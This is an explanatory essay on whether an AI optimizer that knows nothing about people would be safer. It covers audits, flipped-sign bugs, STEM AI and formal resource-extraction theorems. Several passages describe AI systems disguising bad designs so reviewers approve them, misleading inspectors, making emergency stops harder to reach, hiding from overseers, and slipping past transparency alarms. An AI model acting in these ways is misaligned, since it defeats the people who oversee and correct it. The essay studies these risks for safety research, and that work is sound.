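# Whether not knowing about humans prevents an optimizer from harming them

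## What it means for an optimizer not to know about humans

Some researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, propose building powerful systems that know a great deal of science and engineering but nothing about people. They reason that a machine cannot deceive or target people if it has no concept of them. Others reply that a system can harm people without being aware of them. The disagreement is partly factual, and experiments and accident records provide relevant evidence. It also arises because the phrase "not knowing about humans" covers several conditions with quite different consequences.

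### Optimizers, objectives and human models

An *optimizer* is a system or process that searches through possible actions or designs for ones that score high on an *objective*, which is a quantity such as a reward, a score or the number of parts made.

Suppose a company uses an optimizer to design factories. The company gives it a site, a budget and a catalogue of machines. The optimizer proposes layouts, simulates each one, and scores it only by the number of parts it makes in a year. It keeps altering the best layouts until the score stops rising, and the company then builds the layout with the highest score.

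An optimizer does not need a mind. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for things that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because the searching was done by the person who looked for a good way to close bottles. The paper also treats biological evolution, by analogy, as an optimizer that selects organisms for reproductive fitness. This wider use is worth keeping because bacteria that evolve resistance to a drug defeat people's efforts without knowing that people exist.

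A *human model* is any representation, learned or built in, that lets a system predict what people want, believe or do. A system is *human-blind* if it has no human model, or one too poor to predict people's behaviour. A system can acquire a human model without anyone intending it to. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant point out in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models* that even tasks that look independent of people reveal some information about the people who set them. The factory designer's catalogue might list handrails, two-metre doors and floor lighting, and a system good enough at finding patterns could infer from these that something of a certain height walks around in factories and needs to see.

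### Three conditions that look like ignorance

Suppose first that the factory designer has *no concept of people*. Its simulator contains steel, motors and conveyor belts, and the simulated line runs by itself. The system has no variable that could represent a worker who walks onto the real floor, so it makes no judgment about the worker, right or wrong.

A more detailed simulator might include *people as moving objects*, meaning soft obstacles of about 70 kilograms that move across the floor at walking pace and delay the forklifts. The system can then predict where they will be and either route forklifts around them or fence them out, whichever yields more parts. It doesn't represent what they believe, so it can't work out which lies they would believe.

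If the system also had the personnel files, the labour code and a library of psychology, but were still scored the same way, it would have *knowledge without concern*. It could predict which hazards an inspector will look for and which workers will complain, and it would use those predictions to make more parts.

All three versions are *indifferent* to people, meaning that people's condition makes no difference to the objective. For a given number of parts, the score is the same whether the workforce is healthy, injured or dead. Indifference is distinct from blindness, which means having no representation of people, and a system can have either without the other. The third factory designer is indifferent but far from blind. Conversely, if the owners subtracted a penalty for each injury recorded by the local hospital, a system with no concept of people could learn to avoid layouts that raise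 the number of recorded injuries, without representing what that number counts.

People can affect an optimizer's score even if it is indifferent to them. If the score is the number of parts a factory makes, a worker who halts the production line lowers it, and a search for higher scores will respond to that.

### Where existing systems fall

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, is close to a pure case of an optimizer with no concept of people. Its only input is the black and white stones on the board, and it learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the method as a loop in which a search looks ahead through possible continuations to produce high-quality examples of play, a neural network trains on those examples, and the improved network guides the next search. The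 objective is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After three days, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design on games between human experts. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network overtook it in playing strength within the first 24 hours of training. Being better at predicting people's moves did not make a network better at beating them, at least in a game with fixed rules and the whole position in view.

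Gary Marcus, in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), objects to the phrase "without human knowledge" because engineers built a good deal of human knowledge into the program by hand, through the rules, the representation of the board and the search procedure. That is a fair objection to the title, but the knowledge was about Go and would not help anyone predict a Go player's mood or plans. It is harder to set aside the finding in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) that many human chess concepts can be detected in the network of the sister program AlphaZero, which never saw a human game. Those concepts are about chess rather than humans, but a system that works on the same problem as people can come to think about it in some of the same ways, and to that extent it can predict them.

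AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, carries detailed information about what people consist of but has no representation of a person. *Structural biology* reports that its second version learned from more than 170,000 known protein structures. According to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, the program outputs the predicted coordinates of atoms with estimates of confidence. *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction* notes that the published predictions include the human proteome, the full set of proteins in the human body. AlphaFold is also closer to the bottle cap than to the factory designer, because it returns a shape and pursues nothing in the world.

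A driverless car falls in the middle. Its software has to locate pedestrians and predict their paths, and it can do much of that by treating them as objects that move in typical ways. Judging whether someone at the kerb has noticed the car takes a little more than that, so the line between modelling people as moving objects and modelling them as minds is blurry in practice. The car's objective also differs from the factory designer's because it penalizes collisions with people.

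Chatbots are among the AI systems that know the most about humans, because they learn from human writing, which is full of information about what people want, believe and do. According to *Thoughts on Human Models*, an AI trained on human text and video is far more likely to form models of humans than one trained in a computer-generated virtual world. A chatbot's knowledge of people does not determine how much weight its objective gives them.

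### Two intuitions

An optimizer that knows nothing about humans cannot deliberately target them. To trick a safety inspector into approving a dangerous factory layout, for example, a system needs some idea of what inspectors notice and what they will believe. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a good psychological model makes it much easier to hide activity from people, find loopholes they overlook and manipulate them outright. They add that a small design change could turn a system with accurate models of people into one that uses those models to manipulate them. Without such models, these harms are impossible or at least much harder to bring about. A factory-design system that has only ever dealt with steel and motors is very unlikely to plot against the workers. Proposals for human-blind AI rely on this reasoning.

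The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) famously put the opposing intuition this way in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, writing that the AI neither hates people nor loves them, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else." The usual illustration is the paperclip maximizer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagines a superintelligence whose top goal, through a mistake by well-meaning programmers, is to manufacture paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and its plan need not include humans, as enemies or otherwise.

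The example relies on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals find the same means useful, such as resources and continued operation. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares a maker of paperclips with a maker of diamonds. Both need matter and energy, even if their products have nothing in common. Arbital presents convergence as a default with exceptions. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks even the default is overstated. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, he points out that a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as fast as possible would lose time by repurposing your atoms.

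Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. The paperclip maximizer therefore knows people extremely well but does not care about them, so the example cannot by itself show what a system that knows nothing about people would do. In a later passage that Gallow quotes, Bostrom gives two reasons why a superintelligence might destroy people: they might be threats, and they certainly are physical resources. Recognizing someone as a threat requires at least a crude idea of what that person might do, but using someone as raw material does not. Only the second reason therefore applies to a system with no concept of people.

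### Omission and manipulation

The two intuitions mostly concern different harms. *Harm by manipulation* is done by predicting people and steering what they believe or do, for example, if the factory designer words the safety report so that the inspector signs it without visiting the site. *Harm by omission* happens because people are missing from a system's objective or from its model of the world, for example, if the designer puts a solvent vent beside a school because that allows the shortest duct.

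Here, "harm by omission" means harm that occurs because a system's objective leaves people out, even if the system acts forcefully. Ethicists use "omission" differently, to mean refraining from an act, such as failing to pull a man out of a river as opposed to pushing him in. *Be Considerate* (2021) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent to fetch coffee kills everyone in the coffee shop who is in its way. Ethicists would not call that refraining, but it is harm by omission in the sense used here because the robot's objective includes the coffee and leaves out the customers.

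Much harm by omission is a *side effect*, a change to the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalizes. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and so knocks over a vase in its path. They write that an objective covering one aspect of the environment implicitly expresses indifference to the others, and that an optimizer may then cause major disruption for a tiny gain. Designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase once somebody thinks of it, but they cannot list everything that could break.

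### Accidental and adversarial failure

A second distinction concerns how the harm comes about. In an *accidental failure*, nothing in the system selects for the harm or for getting past people's defences. In an *adversarial failure*, the system's search favours certain actions because they defeat people's checks or resistance. (The word "accident" is broader in Amodei and colleagues, who use it for any unintended harm that comes of poor design, so that it takes in both.)

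It is tempting to pair omission with accident and manipulation with adversarial failure. But the factory designer can fail in all four combinations.

| | Accidental failure | Adversarial failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm by omission** | The solvent vent opens beside a school because that duct is the shortest. | Layouts with emergency stops out of easy reach score higher, because the line halts less often. |
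| **Harm by manipulation** | Lights and signs steer workers off the forklift routes; the forecast is wrong for the night shift and sends them under a crane. | The system predicts which pages an inspector reads and describes the hazard on another page. |

An optimizer that doesn't know about people can still make the emergency stops harder for them to use, so its ignorance may not protect them. An emergency stop is an *interruption*, an outside action that stops, overrides or alters what a system is doing. Suppose the owners feed figures from working factories back into the search. The system receives only the information that some lines halt now and then and that halts reduce the number of parts made. It has no representation of a person pressing the button or of the reason for pressing it, but the search still drifts towards layouts where the button is hard to reach.

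*Thoughts on Human Models* describes a related pressure that works through the engineers. They test a system, reject the flawed designs they catch, repair the system and test again. Over many rounds, this process tends to select flawed designs that the tests miss, even if no version of the system modelled a tester. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the one inside a system that models its auditors. That seems plausible, but how much weaker would have to be measured.

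A single machine can have some strategies that require it to represent people and others that don't. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded when there are no messes. It might cover a mess with something it cannot see through, which it could do without any idea of people. Or it might hide whenever people are around so that they cannot tell it about new messes, and then it would have to represent them at least as moving objects.

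### What could count as evidence

Conceptual arguments like those above can show that a kind of harm is possible or that a reassurance is flawed, but not how often the harm would occur. Formal models make it possible to prove that an agent with a given objective, in a given kind of environment, will gather resources or resist interruption. Such a proof applies to real machines only to the extent that its assumptions match them.

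Controlled experiments can test whether the mechanism operates in systems that learn. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes an environment modelled on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent gets reward only for reaching a goal square, and the experimenters watch whether it does something irreversible on the way. Because the grid has no people in it, the environment is a fair test of indifference, but it is a poor guide to how much harm an agent would do outside it. The most informative experiment for this question would run the same system with and without information about people and compare what goes wrong.

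Accident records for industrial robots and driverless cars show how machines have hurt people, and whether the machine failed to detect the person, misjudged them or had no reason to take them into account. These machines do narrow tasks, and people have surrounded them with fences and rules, so a low injury count may be due to those safeguards. Flight controls and microbes are further examples of things that have no model of humans but counteract what people do.

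The balance between omission and manipulation may shift as systems become more capable. The only direct way to find out is to measure the same kind of failure in weaker and stronger systems. Such measurements could show accidental failures becoming rarer while adversarial ones become more common, or both becoming rarer. Either trend might not hold beyond the range of systems measured.

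## Arguments that ignorance of people protects them

Kumar and Garrabrant make the most detailed case for human-blind AI in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They are concerned with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They want researchers to put more effort into designs that work without human models, alongside designs that use them. They offer their arguments as reasons for caution and accept that other considerations might outweigh them.

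These arguments start from the gap between what people would want on reflection and what they approve of with limited information and little time to think. A system that learns from people mostly learns what they approve of, because that is what it can observe. The two usually match, but a system that searches hard for whatever people will approve tends to find the cases where they differ. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become misleading once somebody optimizes for it.

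### Independent audits

Suppose a city wants an AGI to design its mass transit system. The engineers think they have probably dealt with the safety problems but aren't certain. They test the system in a *sandbox*, a closed environment, using data from an invented city and then from stranger invented cities to see how it handles unfamiliar cases. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The engineers then have to decide whether to run the system on the real city and build the result. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more readily if the system had no human model.

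The engineers who review a design can only check whether it looks good to them. If the system has information about transport but none about reviewers, its main way to produce a design that looks good is to produce one that is good. If it also has information about what reviewers like, it can instead produce a bad design that looks good, which may be easier because such a design can take less work than a good one.

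For example, suppose half the designs a system produces are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 designs, they approve 45 good ones and 5 bad ones, so 90% of approved designs are good. Now suppose the system gets a model of the reviewers that lets it disguise its bad designs well enough that 80% of them pass. The reviewers are just as careful as before, but they now approve 45 good designs and 40 bad ones, so only about 53% of approved designs are good, little better than the 50% of all designs that are good.

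Kumar and Garrabrant describe this in terms of *mutual information*, which measures how much you can learn about one thing by knowing another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the reviewers' judgment, which makes the audit less independent. They compare this to an exam, where the mark of a student who studies past papers increasingly reflects skill at passing exams rather than knowledge of the material.

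Even if an optimizer knows nothing about people, repeated rounds of testing and repair still favour flaws that the tests miss. But this selection happens less often than it would if the optimizer had a model of its reviewers. A team might go through a few dozen rounds of repair, whereas a system with such a model can consult it every time it compares two candidate designs.

The transit example is awkward for them, as they half admit, because nobody can plan a metro without knowing where people live, when they travel and how long they will wait before they give up and drive. This objection weakens the audit argument less than it first seems to, because the audit requires ignorance of the reviewers, and a system could treat passengers as a measured flow through stations while knowing nothing about what persuades a planning committee. But committee members are passengers too, so a system that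 learns what annoys people about a station has learned something about what will annoy the committee.

Auditors also find only the problems they look for. If the new tunnels drain the groundwater from under a district and nobody on the committee thinks to check groundwater, the design will pass even though nobody was deceived. Still, an audit gives some protection against harm by omission. When a system has no model of its reviewers, nothing in its search favors designs whose flaws lie where the reviewers don't look, so a careful review has a fair chance of finding them.

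### Bugs and flipped signs

A team with a complete theory of safe AI might still make a mistake in the code. Kumar and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine all the systems that differ from the intended one by a bug or two. Ideally all of these would be safe, since the team may build one by accident. A bug changes how a system's behavior depends on what it knows. If the system knows a great deal about what people value, a bug can make it use that knowledge to harm them.

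In their toy example, engineers intend to build a system for some limited task but instead build one that maximizes an objective without limit, and they accidentally flip the objective's sign. If the objective was about solving puzzles, the machine avoids solving them, but if it was about human satisfaction, the machine works to make people miserable.

OpenAI had a bug of this kind in 2019 while training its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, and also reversed a second term so that the text stayed fluent. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. The episode was harmless, but the mechanism was the same as in the toy example. The ratings contained a precise description of what people didn't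 want, and the bug turned it into a target.

A sign error this blatant is also easy to notice and correct after one run, so it would be catastrophic only in a system that can do irreversible damage before anyone checks it.

The argument from bugs is about how bad the worst outcomes are. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that, whatever the risk of catastrophe from bugs, the very worst catastrophes seem more likely if the system was trained with human models. This gives no reason to think the overall risk of catastrophe is lower without them. Even if its objective had the correct sign, a machine that solves puzzles without limit could use any amount of matter and energy for computers, and people would be in the way. The choice is therefore between a machine that kills people because its objective omits them and one that torments them because its objective includes them with the wrong sign. One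 can reasonably prefer the first, but its ignorance of people doesn't stop it from killing them.

Kumar and Garrabrant add three smaller points. First, if an AI cares about people, outsiders can extort it by threatening them. This is an argument for indifference rather than ignorance, and not an attractive one, because a system that doesn't care enough about hostages to be blackmailed won't protect them either. Second, a very detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and a system that doesn't model people is less likely to create one. Third, people pursue goals, so a system built to predict them may develop parts that pursue goals of their own, although Kumar and Garrabrant expect human models to raise that risk only slightly.

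### Telling thoughts apart

The best-known part of the case is the claim that modelling people is close to manipulating them, but "close" is vague. A program that forecasts how many passengers will board a train predicts human behaviour, but no plausible bug would make it lie to them, because it doesn't choose actions. The claim is persuasive only for systems that already search for ways to achieve a goal.

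*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is an edited conversation between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Garrabrant still thought that a system might slide from modelling people into manipulating them, but his main worry had become that someone looking inside the system could not tell which it was doing.

Suppose the factory designer from the previous section writes a safety report for an inspector. Honest and manipulative versions of the designer would both work out what the inspector doesn't know, but the honest one would add a paragraph to explain it and the manipulative one would leave the inspector uninformed. Both computations represent the inspector, the gaps in the inspector's knowledge and the effect of different wordings. A calculation of the stress in a steel beam represents none of these, so an overseer who finds them in a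 system that should be working only on steel calculations has good reason to switch it off.

Garrabrant guessed that twenty years of serious effort might produce tools that distinguish superintelligent thoughts about physics from thoughts about humans, but he saw no hope of tools that distinguish an attempt to manipulate the overseer from an honest attempt to help. He gave "moderate probability" to the claim that systems which don't model people are significantly easier to align with their makers' intentions, and a small but non-negligible probability to the claim that such systems could save the world.

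This is a better argument than the one about bugs, because it gives developers something to check. They don't have to assume that the system is ignorant of people. They can look, provided that the tools exist. Shah, who is considerably more optimistic about oversight in general, agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its task lies close to manipulation. (He thought a system confined to science the safer choice at somewhat superhuman levels but trusted it much less beyond them.)

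Developers who avoid human models lose a way to correct how a system reasons. They can train it on results alone, such as whether a simulated bridge stays up, which contain little information about people. They could otherwise also give feedback on the reasoning behind the design. According to Bensinger's transcript, Shah argued that such feedback will contain a lot of information about the humans who give it, unless there is a standard of good reasoning that doesn't depend on humans in particular, and that the system will learn this information. Avoiding human models therefore lowers the risk that comes from a system knowing about people, but raises the risk that it reaches its results by reasoning nobody would have approved.

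Shah and Garrabrant mostly disagree about how to respond to this trade-off. Garrabrant thinks the two risks differ enough that researchers should work on both, and that they have neglected avoiding human models. Shah thinks any plan with very little human modelling is much less likely to succeed, and would rather improve oversight. But Shah also thinks a system's task affects how much it models people more than the source of its feedback does, and so favours steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

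If the developers respond to the alarm by retraining the system until the alarm stops, they may get a system that no longer thinks about people, or one whose thoughts about people no longer trigger the alarm. To keep the alarm trustworthy, they would have to discard the system and change something earlier in development, which is expensive. Even then, many rounds of discarding would favour systems whose thoughts about people the tools miss.

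The alarm also doesn't prevent harm by omission. A factory designer could put a solvent vent beside a school while thinking only about solvent, ducts and cost, and Garrabrant's overseer is supposed to allow those thoughts.

### Two designs

Yudkowsky's version of the idea, described on the website Arbital, is the *behaviorist genie*. In Bostrom's terminology, a genie is an AI that carries out a series of limited goals for its user. A behaviorist genie understands material objects and technology very well, but its designers allow it only an approved class of simple models of minds. The name alludes to behaviorist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads.

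Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* and its fuller listing describe the dangers that the restriction should reduce, none of which is a harm by omission. The AI might deceive or manipulate its programmers, run conscious simulations of people, improve itself too easily, or start reasoning about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe.

The requirements are hard to meet. If the AI can modify itself, its designers need a test that certifies computations as not being persons, with no loopholes, while still passing enough harmless computations for the AI to function. They also need a class of human models that is clearly safe, and a reliable way to notice every time the AI models a human. Arbital extends this last requirement to anything that humans partly affect, which would include traffic, prices and the height of door handles. The restriction must also survive when the AI rewrites its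 own code. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists the general problem as *epistemic exclusion*: building an AI that never learns or wants to learn a particular thing, whatever else it learns.

The alternative is an AI with a fixed, fully understood algorithm, whose human monitors must approve each new subject before the AI may think about it. They would never let it think about how to manipulate programmers. But this takes constant vigilance, which Arbital notes would be difficult if the AI tried to open a new line of thought about humans every second. It would take experiments to find out whether anyone can create and maintain such ignorance.

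In a comment that Arbital credits to him under the page, alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered the idea too improbable to deserve attention yet. He would be shocked if developers gave up so much effectiveness for safety, unless the world coordinated extremely well and had run out of other ways to control AI. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier, because he found it hard to imagine that people could more or less solve the control of AI and then have trouble as soon as the AI started thinking about people. He thought a system that fragile would have something deeply wrong with it, and that the fault would probably show up in some other way.

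Christiano's second objection is the more damaging. One could reply, roughly as in the argument from bugs, that a backup is worth having because nobody knows which faults a system contains. This reply works for manipulation, because a system without a model of humans lacks the means to manipulate them. It doesn't work for a system whose objective leaves people out, because that system can harm people without ever thinking about them. The Arbital page doesn't claim otherwise, and says that most of the theory of safe genies, and of AI that lets people correct it, would still have to be worked out.

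*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes *STEM AI*, a design closer to present-day machine learning. Developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. As they train it, they use *transparency tools*, methods for inspecting what a model computes, to make sure it isn't modeling anything outside its sandbox.

Hubinger does not expect the training objective to produce a friendly system. He thinks the best possible STEM AIs would probably be at odds with humans, because acquiring resources and the like would be useful to them. The hope is that a model which never considers the world outside its problems won't act on such goals there, and that leaving out human models makes this restriction easier to enforce. However, a model that thinks only about its problems could still create another model that thinks about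 other things. If engineers ask for a faster way to predict chemical reactions, for example, the model might produce a new learning program, which would not automatically inherit the old program's restrictions. Hubinger suggests either preventing the model from containing any optimizer at all, or ensuring that any optimizer inside it is *myopic*, meaning that it chooses each output by a fixed standard and disregards the consequences.

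In this design, confinement guards against harm by omission. A system with no picture of the outside world makes no plans to use that world's resources, much as AlphaGo Zero makes no plans for anything beyond the board. This ignorance is far wider than ignorance of people, and its protection partly ends when engineers build the system's designs outside the sandbox. A chemical process that scored well on yield may release harmful byproducts that the score didn't measure.

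Hubinger thinks STEM AI could use protein folding and nanotechnology to cure major diseases and bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. But it could not help with alignment research, and he considers it the only one of his eleven proposals with that defect. It is supposed to be safe because it doesn't think about humans at all, so it can't think about how to align other AIs with them. It might therefore speed up the technology for building dangerous AI without making anyone better at building safe AI. Developers could use it on problems that might help alignment indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, though Hubinger is unsure that this would work.

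### The missing remedy for omission

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge, as a difficulty for their own proposal, that explicit objectives usually leave out things people care about, like the vase in the box-moving robot's path. This is a main reason why researchers want machines to work out what people mean, and nobody knows how to automate that without human models. An experienced engineer who is asked for the shortest possible duct will ask about the school next door, because the engineer knows what the client would say if children fell ill. A human-blind system can't do this. A human model isn't enough, since a system can understand people without caring about them, but without one, the people who write the objective have to anticipate everything that matters.

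Withholding human models may therefore increase harm by omission while reducing harm by manipulation. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that ignorance isn't enough on its own. They want researchers to develop ways to measure side effects, contain systems and stop them from exploiting badly written objectives, all without reference to humans. These methods would have to protect the school. Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that penalties on side effects make most sense for agents that act directly in the real world, and that such agents are likely to need human models.

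Arguments like these can establish that some harms require a model of humans and others don't, but not whether a system without one is safer overall. That depends on how much less often it gets a bad design past its reviewers, and how much more often it leaves out something people would have wanted. The answer probably varies with the task. A designer that knows nothing about its reviewers could well be the safer choice for a transit system, because there is a century of experience of what goes wrong and plenty of specialists can check for it. An honest audit offers much less protection with a new kind of nanotechnology, since nobody yet knows what to check.

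## Formal models of an agent indifferent to people

A system that never tries to deceive anyone can still use up what people need. Two mathematical models describe when this would happen. In one, an *agent* (an optimizer that acts step by step) gathers resources from a place that its objective ignores. In the other, the agent's objective covers only some of the things people value, and pursuing it reduces the rest.

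### Regions and lunches

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a model to check whether a powerful AI would leave people alone. Some writers expect it to, because resources are plentiful elsewhere or because it would gain more from trade than from theft.

The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent takes an action in each region, and the region's next state depends only on its current state and that action. The agent also has a pool of resources, which can include energy, matter, machines and techniques. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Regions affect each other only through this pool.

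The agent's *utility*, the number it maximizes, is a sum over regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent picks the feasible plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value for every state of that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suppose that people live in a region h, but the agent has no variable that records this.

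A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that may borrow resources, as long as every step returns at least what it borrowed and some step produces something new. Suppose the factory designer also runs the building site and has a saw lying idle. It can take the saw to a nearby wood, fell the trees, bring the saw back and keep the timber. A *free lunch*, such as picking up fallen branches, borrows nothing. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan for the other regions if it borrows only what that plan leaves idle.

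By Theorem 1, if a cheap lunch in region i is compatible with some optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan gathers resources from region i, so an indifferent agent may do so. Suppose region i is a wood whose state doesn't matter to the agent, and the cheap lunch is felling trees with a saw that the agent always gets back. Adding the felling to an optimal plan that leaves the wood alone never leaves the agent with fewer resources than it had under the original plan, so it can still do everything else it had planned. The other regions end up in the same states, and the state of the wood doesn't count, so the new plan is also optimal.

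In a tie, the agent could just as well leave the wood standing. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it won't. If u is the best score the agent can achieve in the other regions without any resources from region i, and resources from a compatible cheap lunch in region i would let it beat u, then every optimal plan takes something from region i. This is because a plan that gathers nothing from region i scores at most u plus whatever constant the agent assigns to that region, while a plan that uses the timber scores more than u plus the same constant.

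Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares a little about the state of region i. Let Δ be the largest difference that this state can make to the agent's score. If the resources would raise the score elsewhere above u + Δ, every optimal plan still takes something from region i. Suppose the factory scores 100 without the timber and 130 with it. If the difference between a healthy wood and a ruined one is worth 20 points, the agent takes timber, because it gains 30 points and loses at most 20. If the difference is worth 40 points, the theorem does not apply.

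*New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the condition in words. It says that the resources must be useful enough to outweigh what the agent uses up in extracting them. The theorems don't show that the agent takes everything, and the "something" it takes could be one branch.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a toy world to show how far extraction can go. Each region in it is a row of bits. A bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy per region to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Its score is the number of 1s in each region, multiplied by that region's weight.

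One example has two regions of four bits each. Region g has weight 1 and starts as 0000. Region h, where the people live, has weight 0 and starts as 1011. The agent starts with no energy.

| Step | Action in h | Action in g | h | g | Energy left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1011 | 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | burn | none | X011 | 0000 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | burn | flip | XX11 | 1000 | 1 | 1 |
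| 3 | burn | flip | XXX1 | 1100 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | burn | flip | XXXX | 1110 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | none | flip | XXXX | 1111 | 0 | 4 |

The agent can't score 4 any other way, because flipping all of g takes four units of energy and only h can supply them. If it left h alone, it would have to burn two bits of g to flip the other two, and would score 2. Sparing even one bit of h would lower its score by a point.

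Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove the general result for regions of m bits. If the other regions contain at least m zeros and the agent gives each of those regions some weight, every optimal plan burns all the bits in h or all but one. A plan that left two bits of h unburned wouldn't be optimal, because the agent could have scored higher. If a zero remained elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the two bits to flip it. If no zero remained, the agent must have burned a bit outside h, because h had supplied too little energy to flip all the zeros. It could have burned one of the two bits in h instead, and then burned the other to set the bit outside h to 1.

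The one-bit exception arises when the other regions contain more zeros than the agent can flip by burning all of h. For example, with a third region of weight 1 that starts as 0111, the agent can either burn all of h and leave one zero unflipped, or burn that zero and spare one bit of h. Both plans score 7.

How much of h the agent burns depends on how much it has left to do. If g started as 1110, the agent would need only one unit of energy to finish, and it could leave three bits of h intact and still reach its goal. Whether real systems would take enough to cause a catastrophe is a separate question. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) raises it as an objection to the best-known theorems about AI and power.

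Giving h a small weight doesn't protect it. With a weight of 0.1, the agent in the two-region example still burns all four bits of h, because each bit is worth ten times as much to it as energy for g. With a weight of 10, it burns a bit of g to turn h into 1111. If the people in h preferred 1011, neither outcome gives them what they wanted. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent with values of its own pushes every region to some extreme, and that people's preferences are unlikely to be met at those extremes.

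The agent needs no concept of people to do this. It has to predict that burning a bit yields energy, and it would make the same prediction if h were empty. In the model, this behavior represents using people as raw material.

### Objectives that leave something out

People can also lose because the things they value depend on the same limited resources as whatever the agent is maximizing. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, each of which people want more of. The attributes share a limit, so they can't all increase indefinitely, and each has a minimum value. The agent's objective includes only some of them. The paper's only assumption about how the agent works is that it eventually raises its objective as high as the limit allows.

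They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective doesn't mention ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective does mention.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth works through a case with two attributes, x and y. Let x be a factory's output and y the cleanness of the town's air. People value the total, x + y. The attributes share a limit, 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of either uses up more of the limit than the last. Neither can fall below 0. The best possible state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. The objective includes only output, and the world starts with both attributes at 3.

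| Output (x) | Clean air (y) | Total | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | start |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | spare resources used up |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | back to the starting total |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 | |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 | clean air at its floor |

People benefit at first. The harm begins once the agent has used up the slack and can increase output only by reducing clean air, with each additional unit of output requiring a larger reduction. If the floor for clean air were −10 instead of 0, the agent would still reduce clean air to the floor. It would gain about 0.07 units of output, and the total would fall to about −5.7.

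Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalizes this. The agent will eventually push total value below any level you name, provided that some unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor and that a condition called *compactness* holds. Roughly, compactness means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. The condition typically holds when, as people have more of an attribute, it matters less to them or takes more resources to increase.

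Neth points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee a loss given the attributes' actual floors. If both attributes start at 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, and people end up slightly better off. Neth also objects that compactness can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get, although incomplete objectives do damage in those cases too. Neth's alternative, *Actual Balance*, requires that some attribute missing from the objective is above its floor today, and that any state in which it hits the floor is worse than today. Maximizing the objective then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This seems right if the missing attribute is breathable air, since no number of factory parts would make up for having none. The condition doesn't determine how long the decline would take.

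A more questionable assumption is that everything people value counts against the shared limit. Clean air competes with output because filters cost money, but friendship between neighbours uses none of a factory's budget, so an agent has no reason to reduce it. The assumption becomes more plausible as an agent's reach grows, because friendship depends on people staying alive, which takes land, food and energy.

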